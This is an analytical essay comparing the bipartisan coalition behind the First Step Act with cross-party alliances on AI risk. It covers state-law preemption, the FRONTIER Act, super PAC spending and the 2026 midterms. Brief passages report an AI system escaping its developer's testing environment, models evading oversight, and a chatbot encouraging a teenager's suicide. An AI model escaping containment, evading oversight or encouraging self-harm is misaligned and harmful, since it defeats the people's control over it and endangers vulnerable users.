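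The First Step Act remained law after Trump returned to office. He made Alice Johnson his adviser on pardons, and Josh Smith, a former federal prisoner he had pardoned, became deputy director of the Bureau of Prisons. In March 2025 the Bureau cut the maximum halfway house time under an older law, the Second Chance Act, from 365 days to 60, citing a lack of money, but it reversed the cut in April. In June it announced that prisoners could combine that time with their First Step Act credits. Brett Tolman of Right on Crime, another of the coalition's founders, called the plan "a new chapter", according to Davis Vanguard's *Bureau of Prisons to Fully Implement First Step and Second Chance Acts* (2025). That October the Bureau changed how it calculates placement dates, so that prisoners should see results from their credits sooner, according to Sharman's *BOP Announces New Conditional Placement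 Date Calculation*.

A larger change came in 2026. The Bureau had long refused credit for time spent in custody before people reached their assigned prison. In April, the federal appeals court in Boston held that prisoners could earn credits in state custody before arriving, according to Muyskens (2026), in *Federal Inmates Can Earn Credits In State Lockup, 1st Circ. Says*. New rules followed in August that let thousands of people start earning credits earlier and cover some Americans serving sentences imposed by foreign courts, according to IANS's *US expands prision time credits for foreign sentences* (2026). Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Pushing Back on the Bureau of Prisons* attributes the change to prisoners such as Brian DiPippa, who represented himself in court and won. The timing supports that account, although the administration chose to change the rule when it could have kept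 fighting such cases.

In September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) also set up an office for the act that reports directly to the bureau's director. Releases had already risen from about 1,100 a month between late 2023 and September 2025 to about 1,300 a month after that.

Elsewhere the administration's record is harsher. Its lawyers defended the old sentences in *Rutherford*. In July 2025 Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which extended mandatory minimums to a broad class of fentanyl-related drugs. Many Democrats voted for it, though the ACLU and the Leadership Conference objected. Trump's 2025 order on regulatory crimes mainly helps people who never go to prison. Neff reported in *Prison Policy Gives Trump Administration New Way to Punish Enemies* (2026) that the Bureau had quietly changed its rules so that Attorney General Todd Blanche can decide alone where any federal prisoner serves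 time. Lawyers and families who welcome earlier transfers have reason to worry about that power, because a transfer to a distant prison can undo much of what the First Step Act did to keep people near home.

### Who still works together

The partners still cooperate, but in smaller groups and mostly to carry out the existing law. Four Democrats, including Durbin, and Representative John Rutherford, a Florida Republican and former sheriff, asked for GAO's study of halfway houses. Senators and the libertarian Cato Institute sided with the defendants in *Hewitt*. FAMM is asking the White House for clemency for people who could return to prison because of the *Rutherford* case. Van Jones and Jessica Jackson went on to work with the REFORM Alliance, which the rapper Jay-Z and several wealthy investors launched in 2019 to change state probation and parole laws. They have again worked with Republican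 legislators there.

Colleen Eren, the sociologist who studied the coalition, is now a senior fellow at the libertarian Reason Foundation. Eren and Dershowitz (2026), in *First Step Act implementation tweaks get closer to the law's intent*, call the Bureau's new rules a step in the right direction but say that the act's broader shortcomings need legislation. Few people in the coalition would disagree, but since December 2018 they have not had a president, a committee chairman and a majority leader all willing to move the same sentencing bill.

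### Did a small success lead to more?

Edwin Meese had warned that legislators lose interest once they pass one reform, while Hopwood expected a first success to give them the confidence to pass another. The House votes support Hopwood's view. The House passed the two versions of the First Step Act with 360 and 358 votes, and three years later, after murders had risen, it passed the EQUAL Act with 361. Few members had decided by then that their earlier vote was a mistake.

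The Senate is better evidence for Meese, but only partly. The EQUAL Act failed there because Grassley wanted a smaller change, Democratic leaders feared an election-year fight, and no president was pressing Republicans to vote for it. Trump's influence had mattered in 2018 partly because he could protect fellow Republicans, which Biden could not do. Dominguez (2026), in *One Bill Trump Is Likely to Support*, blames Democrats for neglecting the issue under Biden and thinks a follow-up law could pass in 2027. The argument is plausible about Trump, who a White House official says is still proud of the act, but weaker about Congress, where no follow-up sentencing bill has reached a Senate vote.

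The way opponents now argue gives some support to Benjamin Levin's worry that a modest reform would make the rest of the system look acceptable. In a November 2026 op-ed in The Hill, Joshua Crawford of the Georgia Center for Opportunity defended the size of the prison population, arguing that prison keeps violent people off the street, and wrote that the system "can always be tweaked to avoid injustices". BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) answered that his figures on violent offenders came from state prisons and that the federal government was not yet applying the credits it already owed. That reply is fair, but it defends only the existing law and does not address whether sentences are too long.

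The First Step Act made later prison reforms easier. Congress increased program funding far beyond what the act had authorized, passed the prison oversight law almost unanimously, and kept the act's time credits when prominent Republicans attacked them. The act did much less for sentencing reform, and the people who lost most were those left out of the 2018 sentence reductions. Even so, they would probably have gained nothing if reformers had rejected the bill and waited. McConnell controlled the Senate for two more years, and the murder rate had jumped by the time he lost it.

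## Who has allied across party lines over AI risk, and where do they disagree?

In late 2026 Congress had still not passed safety rules for the most advanced AI systems (frontier models). Several states have, and many AI companies want Congress to replace the state rules with a single national standard. The largest cross-party alliance over AI risk formed in 2025 to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Its members have since argued about whether to accept such an override, called preemption, in return for federal safety rules.

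### The camps

Woolf interviewed several of the allies for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* and found that they distrust the AI industry for different reasons.

| Camp | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network | Catastrophes such as mass deaths or loss of human control, along with present harms |
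| Child safety advocates | Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide | Chatbots that exploit or endanger children |
| Unions | Union leaders who fought the 2025 ban on state laws | Jobs |
| Religious conservatives | Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 | The special place of human beings in creation |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Senator Josh Hawley | The power of technology companies over families and states |
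| Progressives in Congress | Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders | Corporate power, civil rights and jobs |
| Companies that back some rules | Anthropic, which makes the Claude models | Catastrophic risk, managed by rules that let development continue |

Allies can reject each other's premises. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that building a mind greater than the human one is among the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Roger McNamee, an investor and left-wing critic of the industry, said AI is only statistics applied to stored data. He thinks it could threaten humanity only by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution.

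Their opponents, often called accelerationists, want light regulation and fast development. They include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas.

### The 99-1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she would have voted no if she had known about the provision. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, realized that the ban would undo protections for children her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years.

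Senate budget rules protected the bill from a filibuster, so Republicans could have kept the ban without Democratic votes. Opponents therefore had to persuade some Republicans. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported "American AI dominance" but could not accept the loss of state powers. Senators Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin broke with their party and opposed the ban.

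Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions, but it collapsed that night after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, then offered an amendment to remove the ban. The amendment passed 99-1 on July 1.

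The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone knew the ban lacked the votes, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans for a majority against the ban, and Blackburn was the fourth. The alliance won because it took a handful of Republican votes away from the ban, which its members could do without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain.

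The ban's supporters tried again that November, when Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has responded to each move by arguing that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

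That argument may be right, but pressure can work before a court rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires notice. But by June, other states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

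### The statement against superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building them.

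The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed too, as did Prince Harry, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. This was a wider range of people than any AI bill has attracted. But signing did not commit anyone to supporting a particular law, and the statement did not say who would enforce the ban or how.

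Many people who worry about AI do not want to stop it. The ministers who wrote to the White House asked for the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly". Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the statement divisive in *A Coalition For The Future* and says it confirmed many observers' biggest concerns about the safety movement. He was trying at the time to broker peace between safety advocates and accelerationists, and the statement made that harder, so he is not a neutral judge. But the difficulty was real, because a company can agree to audits of its models more easily than to a ban on what it is trying to build.

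The people who signed could also disagree about the conditions for lifting the ban. If scientists became confident that they could control superintelligence, signers who feared only an accident might be satisfied, but those who share Allen's religious objection would still be opposed.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members of each party in releasing a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the exchange at the center of the draft.

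On the safety side, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would cover the risk that a model evades oversight while the company uses it internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

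In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how AI models are developed, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but state legislatures could not write stricter ones.

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). ARI had begun running ads against Trahan in Massachusetts before the draft came out. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it because he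 thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempted, and that those laws already did more for children and consumers than the draft would.

Obernolte and Trahan then took the frontier safety rules out of the larger draft, Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). They introduced the rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its requirements vary by developer size and include independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption is also much narrower. States could not add obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but the bill protects their general laws, protections for minors and rules for people who use or deploy AI.

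Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline for a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which means federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place.

The difference between a floor and a ceiling is easiest to see with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days, while New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Suppose Congress chose 15 days:

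| State | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 15 days | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days | 15 days |
| A state with no rule | 15 days | 15 days |

If the federal law set only a floor, a company operating nationwide would still have to meet New York's deadline, so it would not get the single set of rules that accelerationists want. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether a state law is "more protective", and that is harder to tell for audits than for deadlines.

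### Why blocking has been easier than passing

Cross-party alliances have passed some AI laws, mostly about harms that voters can easily picture. Cruz, who championed the ban on state laws, sponsored the Take It Down Act of 2025 with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The law targets intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Melania Trump supported it. In September 2026 the House passed a bill on who should pay for the power that data centers use, the Associated Press reported.

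On catastrophic risk, the cross-party alliances have only blocked proposals. The existing frontier safety laws came from California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship and can pass laws without Republican votes.

Leicht predicted this difficulty in the fall of 2025. He argued that child safety groups and unions readily opposed a ten-year ban because it threatened every group's favorite law, but that they would be much harder to unite behind a bill on frontier safety. Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that a group worried about jobs has no reason to use its influence on loss of control when it could ask for a law about jobs. Safety advocates hope to attach their own clauses to popular bills on other subjects, but Leicht expected sponsors to drop those clauses first when they needed one more vote.

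He therefore urged safety groups to negotiate with accelerationists before the midterms. The safety groups would accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for strong federal rules on frontier models that went beyond California's existing requirements and perhaps included tests before release. He thought both camps would lose influence as AI became a bigger political issue, so each should secure its main demand while it could.

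ARI and its allies took the opposite view. They thought waiting would bring a better offer, because AI was becoming more important to voters and states were passing laws. They also had commitments to the partners who had helped defeat the ban. In *The Flood*, written a month after the draft came out, Leicht concedes that most of those partners would never trade state laws for narrow safety rules. If ARI had accepted the draft, it would probably have lost those partners.

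The rewritten FRONTIER Act supports ARI's position. Five months after ARI rejected a three-year freeze, the bill's lead Democrat was proposing to keep every stronger state law. Leicht was right that accelerationists would become weaker, but that didn't push frontier safety off the agenda as he expected. The new version is better, but it is still a draft. Industry has less reason to support a minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in place, and Republicans who joined Obernolte to get a uniform standard may drop out.

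Leicht also objects to ARI's methods. He says the ads against Trahan left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to school shootings, with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He doubts the bill would have passed anyway, and worries more that the next politician willing to try an unusual compromise will expect the same treatment. An alliance that needs Republican sponsors can't ignore that risk, even though it is harder to measure than a change in a bill's text.

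### Present harms, liability and the companies

The dispute over which harms matter began before the alliance. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, August 2024) described a feud between "doomers", who feared catastrophe, and "ethicists", who cared about surveillance, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Ethicists suspected that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm companies were already doing, while doomers treated present harms as trivial by comparison.

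Arnold and Toner listed measures that both sides could support for their own reasons: more technical expertise in government, better ways to measure what AI systems can do, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. Draft bills in Congress have since included audits, disclosure and incident reporting. The two sides therefore agree on more of what a federal bill should contain than one would expect from their old quarrel, but preemption keeps them from supporting one together.

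Liability, or who pays when AI causes harm, is less settled. Arnold and Toner thought both camps agreed that developers should pay for damage from unreasonably dangerous systems. Families like the Raines want to hold a company responsible in court. Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son Adam to kill himself and offered to write his suicide note. The June draft relied on daily fines for breaking its safety rules, which would punish a company without compensating anyone. The FRONTIER Act's protection for general state law would probably still allow suits like the Raines', but the courts would decide what that protection covered.

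The allies also disagree about working with AI companies. Anthropic wants stronger safeguards and spends heavily to promote them, while competing to build the systems that worry its allies. Leicht says a left-wing populist might gladly campaign on AI risk but would refuse to deal with groups tied to the companies. He expects the problem to grow, because many employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their firms go public, and some will want to spend the money on safety. These employees disagree about whether the government should lock down the labs, nationalize them or let them release models gradually under public scrutiny.

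### Who pays

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, did most of the AI-related spending in 2026. Each has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
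| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, which gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections, but the nonprofit can still use the money for advocacy. Leicht describes ARI as connected to the Public First network. An AI company therefore helps fund the safety side's main political network, although that side also includes unions and populists who distrust AI companies.

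Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future and Public First together spent more than $20 million on the race. Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, and Public First spent even more to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Leicht says the fight scared other candidates away from AI altogether, and that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a stand.

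After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Brockman and Amodei among the executives Trump met that day, so donors to both super PAC networks took part. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and promised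 to support more data centers. He told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", which will make a ban on superintelligence harder to explain to anyone who adopts that usage.

The accord gives safety groups a version of the independent audits they wanted and leaves state laws in place. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the June draft's rules could have faced fines of $1 million a day, while one that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment. On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the audits are thorough, Congress could write them into law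 with less resistance, but companies can cite even weak audits as a reason not to change the law.

The promise on data centers put Trump at odds with many of the voters the populist right speaks for. Five weeks later, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3. Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than it did on any other competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. According to figures in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million in four Senate races. All four Republicans it backed lost.

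Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 backing Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, and he lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans were losing across the country that year, so the results are weak evidence of how voters judged either side's AI policies.

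The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, though only about data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. People who vote against a data center because of noise or electricity prices do not necessarily support audits of frontier models.

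If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trahan's party will then control the House, which makes a federal minimum standard that states can exceed more likely than a limit on what states can require. But the bill will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

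## Which lessons from the First Step Act apply to AI risk coalitions?

Few people have applied the history of the First Step Act to AI. Stand Together offers the partnership between Van Jones and Mark Holden as a model for unlikely alliances in general. In *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, Andrew Freedman draws on cannabis regulation for advice on building AI coalitions. The parallels that follow are therefore mostly inferences, and several are weak.

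### One bill, several reasons

The First Step Act's supporters agreed on a text but not on what was wrong with prisons. The FRONTIER Act has also attracted people with different outlooks. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called it "light-touch", and Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who was pleased that the revision had "new teeth". The quotations show that people can back the bill for nearly opposite reasons, but they don't measure its popularity, because Trahan's staff chose them.

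The First Step Act's supporters wanted the same outcome. A racial justice campaigner and a libertarian could both measure success by how much sooner prisoners went home. But members of AI risk coalitions often want different things. An audit for catastrophic risk does nothing for a worker who fears losing a job, and rules on children's chatbots do little to prevent loss of human control over AI.

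### The clause one partner needs

Koch Industries let the First Step Act pass without the criminal intent rule it wanted. It also wanted shorter sentences, so it still had a reason to support the bill. The closest AI equivalent is federal preemption of state laws, which sponsors would find harder to leave out. Many AI companies and their Republican allies would accept federal safety rules mainly in exchange for relief from state laws, so they may have no reason to support a bill without preemption.

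Narrowing the preemption clause looks more promising. The clause in the June draft covered state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks most AI safety advocates would have supported the draft, or stopped opposing it, if it had clearly displaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

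But Bullock doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California restriction on meat sales because the restriction in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbot deployment could be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their chatbots. A Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted too.

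The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, now backs the bill because it leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to Lori Trahan's office. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that states would lose their powers at once, while the new system of private auditors could take years to set up. Unlike the June version, the July clause has no end date. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but also wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Both of these objections are about timing, which sponsors can fix more easily than a conflict of principle.

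Giving up liability would be riskier. Under Illinois's audit law, AI companies pay their own auditors, so auditors who are lenient should win more business. Bullock thinks only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors. A coalition that traded away the right to sue for audits could weaken the audits too.

### Holding out

Holding out for sentencing reform worked in 2018 mainly because Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was holding out too. ARI had no such ally when it rejected the June AI draft, but the sponsors still improved the text. Bullock describes the sponsors as relatively junior members who did not appear to have their party leaders' backing, so they needed support from outside groups. From January, Democratic leaders and committee chairs will be able to refuse a bill they think is too weak, as Grassley did.

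Grassley got a law passed, while ARI has so far helped improve draft bills. Delay hurt prisoners in 2018, and many of their families asked reformers to accept the bill. On AI, delay can seem almost harmless because state laws stay in force while Congress argues.

Bullock disagrees, because the executive branch acts in the meantime. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised, using powers Congress had designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. Groups that reject a federal bill may therefore keep the state laws they want to protect but also get more decisions like this one.

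### Insiders and political cover

Relying on Jared Kushner was risky. An advocate who met him in 2017 recalls in The Hill that even Kushner wasn't sure Trump, his father-in-law, would accept the policy. The AI campaign has no obvious equivalent to Kushner. Several AI chief executives have access to Trump, but they run the companies that a law would regulate.

An AI law would also need an insider to keep championing it after Trump signed it. Judges could apply the First Step Act's new sentencing rules without the Justice Department's support. But the June AI draft left much of its detail to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.

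In 2018, police endorsements and conservative scorecards helped protect Republicans who voted for the First Step Act. Leicht thinks AI safety groups are too few and too alike to do the same. He argues in *The Flood* that a bill can't reach 60 Senate votes unless supporters can make the case "in all languages". He says a candidate on the right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment.

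National security officials may be the nearest equivalent to the police union, since opponents would struggle to portray them as enemies of American technology. Leicht makes a similar point about Emil Michael and Sean Cairncross, two hawkish officials who don't fit the usual image of an AI safety advocate. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act.

Such endorsements may still offer less protection than they did in 2018. Republicans then feared being called soft on crime, and a police union's endorsement could answer that charge. Legislators who support AI rules also fear money being spent against them. Leicht imagines a super PAC calling congressional offices, mentioning its $100 million, and listing groups to avoid. An endorsement can't match that money, although the industry's poor results in November should make the threat less frightening.

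### Partners who might profit

The economist Bruce Yandle called some alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Arnold Ventures has applied to criminal justice reform. Baptists supported Prohibition for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because they made money from illegal alcohol. Koch looked a little like a bootlegger in the intent dispute, but it kept supporting the First Step Act even though the act offered the company almost nothing. This suggests judging other partners by whether they still support a bill after it loses the part that would help them.

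Anthropic is harder to judge this way because almost any frontier AI law would affect its main business. The company would have to pay for audits, but stricter standards might cost some competitors more. Bullock reports that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law with a brief, general description of its safety practices, while its competitors typically reveal much more. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents. A company would support that power whether it wanted safer AI or simply wanted to burden a rival.

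Allies would learn more from how AI companies treat provisions that could cause them trouble, such as protection for their own whistleblowers. Allies also need to know who else has a stake in the legislation. Freedman's organization Fathom and AVERI both promote the kind of independent checking that the FRONTIER Act would require. They bring expertise, but legislators shouldn't treat their support as disinterested.

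### Funding and enforcement

The First Step Act promised enough places outside prison for prisoners who had earned a transfer, but many still waited. Trump's first budget request for the act fell far short of the authorized amount. The June AI draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would oversee the audits, but Congress would have had to approve the spending separately.

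*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists civil penalties and injunctions for AI developers that break the draft's rules. Bullock found a gap in them, because CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. The draft also protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law, even though a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Bullock prefers Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to the public. Trahan's office signaled it might fix both problems, but ARI complains that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

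An AI law needs clear enforcement powers even more than the First Step Act did. Prisoners could often tell when the Bureau of Prisons owed them credits, and some sued. The public can't see whether an AI company has ignored its auditor, and few people would have grounds to sue before anyone was hurt. If the law doesn't give someone the information and power to enforce it, a failure to comply could go unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

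Bullock would still accept an imperfect start, because a later administration, or the same one after a scare, could use powers that Congress had already granted. The history of the First Step Act partly supports this. Its time credits took three years to start working, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

### Hopwood's five questions and the June draft

Hopwood designed his five questions for prison bills. Applied to the June 2026 draft, some of them fit badly.

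| Question | Answer for the June draft | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it increase fairness and safety while relying less on prison? | It would strengthen federal oversight but remove some state protections | Partial, because nothing corresponds to using prison less |
| Does it reduce racial disparities? | Not directly, and it could displace state rules on automated decisions about people | Poor, because the safety rules concern catastrophes |
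| Do the people it directly affects support it? | Child safety advocates opposed it, but future victims of a catastrophe can't be consulted | Poor, because a catastrophe could affect anyone |
| Is a better bill realistic in the near future? | A better text was, since the sponsors introduced one seven weeks later, but passage was uncertain | Good |
| Will it lead to further reform? | It would build federal expertise but stop states from passing stronger laws on AI development for three years | Good |

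The last two questions fit best, and they count against the draft. Hopwood expected states to copy the First Step Act, and they were free to go further. The AI draft would have blocked many of the stronger laws that Bullock expects states to pass from 2027 to 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

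Bullock reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning. In Bullock's view, the draft had the best federal safety rules anyone had publicly introduced, but its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would have done more harm than good.

Hopwood's case for compromise also depended on a condition that is not among his five questions. He said reformers should not hold up a bill that moved people out of prison without lengthening anyone's sentence. Partial reform is easier to accept if it takes nothing away, and while the First Step Act nearly met that condition, the AI draft would have ended protections that some states had already passed. Someone could therefore share Hopwood's belief in gradual reform and still reject the draft.

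### Why AI is a harder case

Legislators could meet people who stood to benefit from the First Step Act. Hopwood cites an estimate that 113 million Americans have had a close family member in jail or prison. Former prisoners lobbied in person, and Alice Johnson gave Trump a sympathetic example to remember when opponents brought up Willie Horton. Parents such as Matthew Raine can do something similar for child safety, but advocates of AI audits can't introduce senators to the people whom audits would save from a future catastrophe.

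Incidents may partly fill that gap. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. An escape shows that containment can fail, but it doesn't show legislators which people a particular bill would help.

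Prison reformers also had results from the states. According to a Vera Institute count that Hopwood cites, 46 states changed their sentencing or prison policies in 2014 and 2015, through at least 201 bills, executive orders and ballot measures. Republican governors could tell Trump that their prison populations and crime had both fallen. State AI laws are much newer, and states haven't yet shown how much these laws improve safety. Even if one worked, it would be hard to prove that it had prevented a rare disaster. States have shown which kinds of AI rules can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that they had passed modest rules resembling what companies already did, while the strictest proposals had failed.

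Opponents of AI regulation are also far richer than the sheriffs and prosecutors who fought the First Step Act. One opponent, Leading the Future, began with $100 million. Safety groups have wealthy donors too, but Leicht thinks the two sides waste money when they spend against each other in the same races.

The largest difference is that some AI harms could be irreversible. A prisoner who goes home a year early benefits even if Congress never passes another reform, but an AI law that prevents several disasters could still miss one that can't be undone.

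This doesn't make partial measures useless. Suppose four AI companies each have a 0.5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster over some period, while a fifth, less careful company has an 8 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the risks are independent:

| Law | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| No law | 9.8 percent |
| Halves the risk at the four careful companies | 8.9 percent |
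| Halves the risk at the less careful company | 5.9 percent |

A modest law can thus be worth a great deal if it changes the behavior of the least careful developer. It is worth less if it mostly requires what careful companies already do, or if the least careful developer is in another country, beyond the reach of Congress.

### The debate over incremental deals

Bullock argues for a federal law soon because governments need time to learn how to regulate AI. AI could create serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. Bullock thinks these problems might require complex regulation that only the federal government could manage, and that it can't build the expertise in a few months. On this view, even a limited audit system is valuable because it gives officials practice before they have to manage anything more complex.

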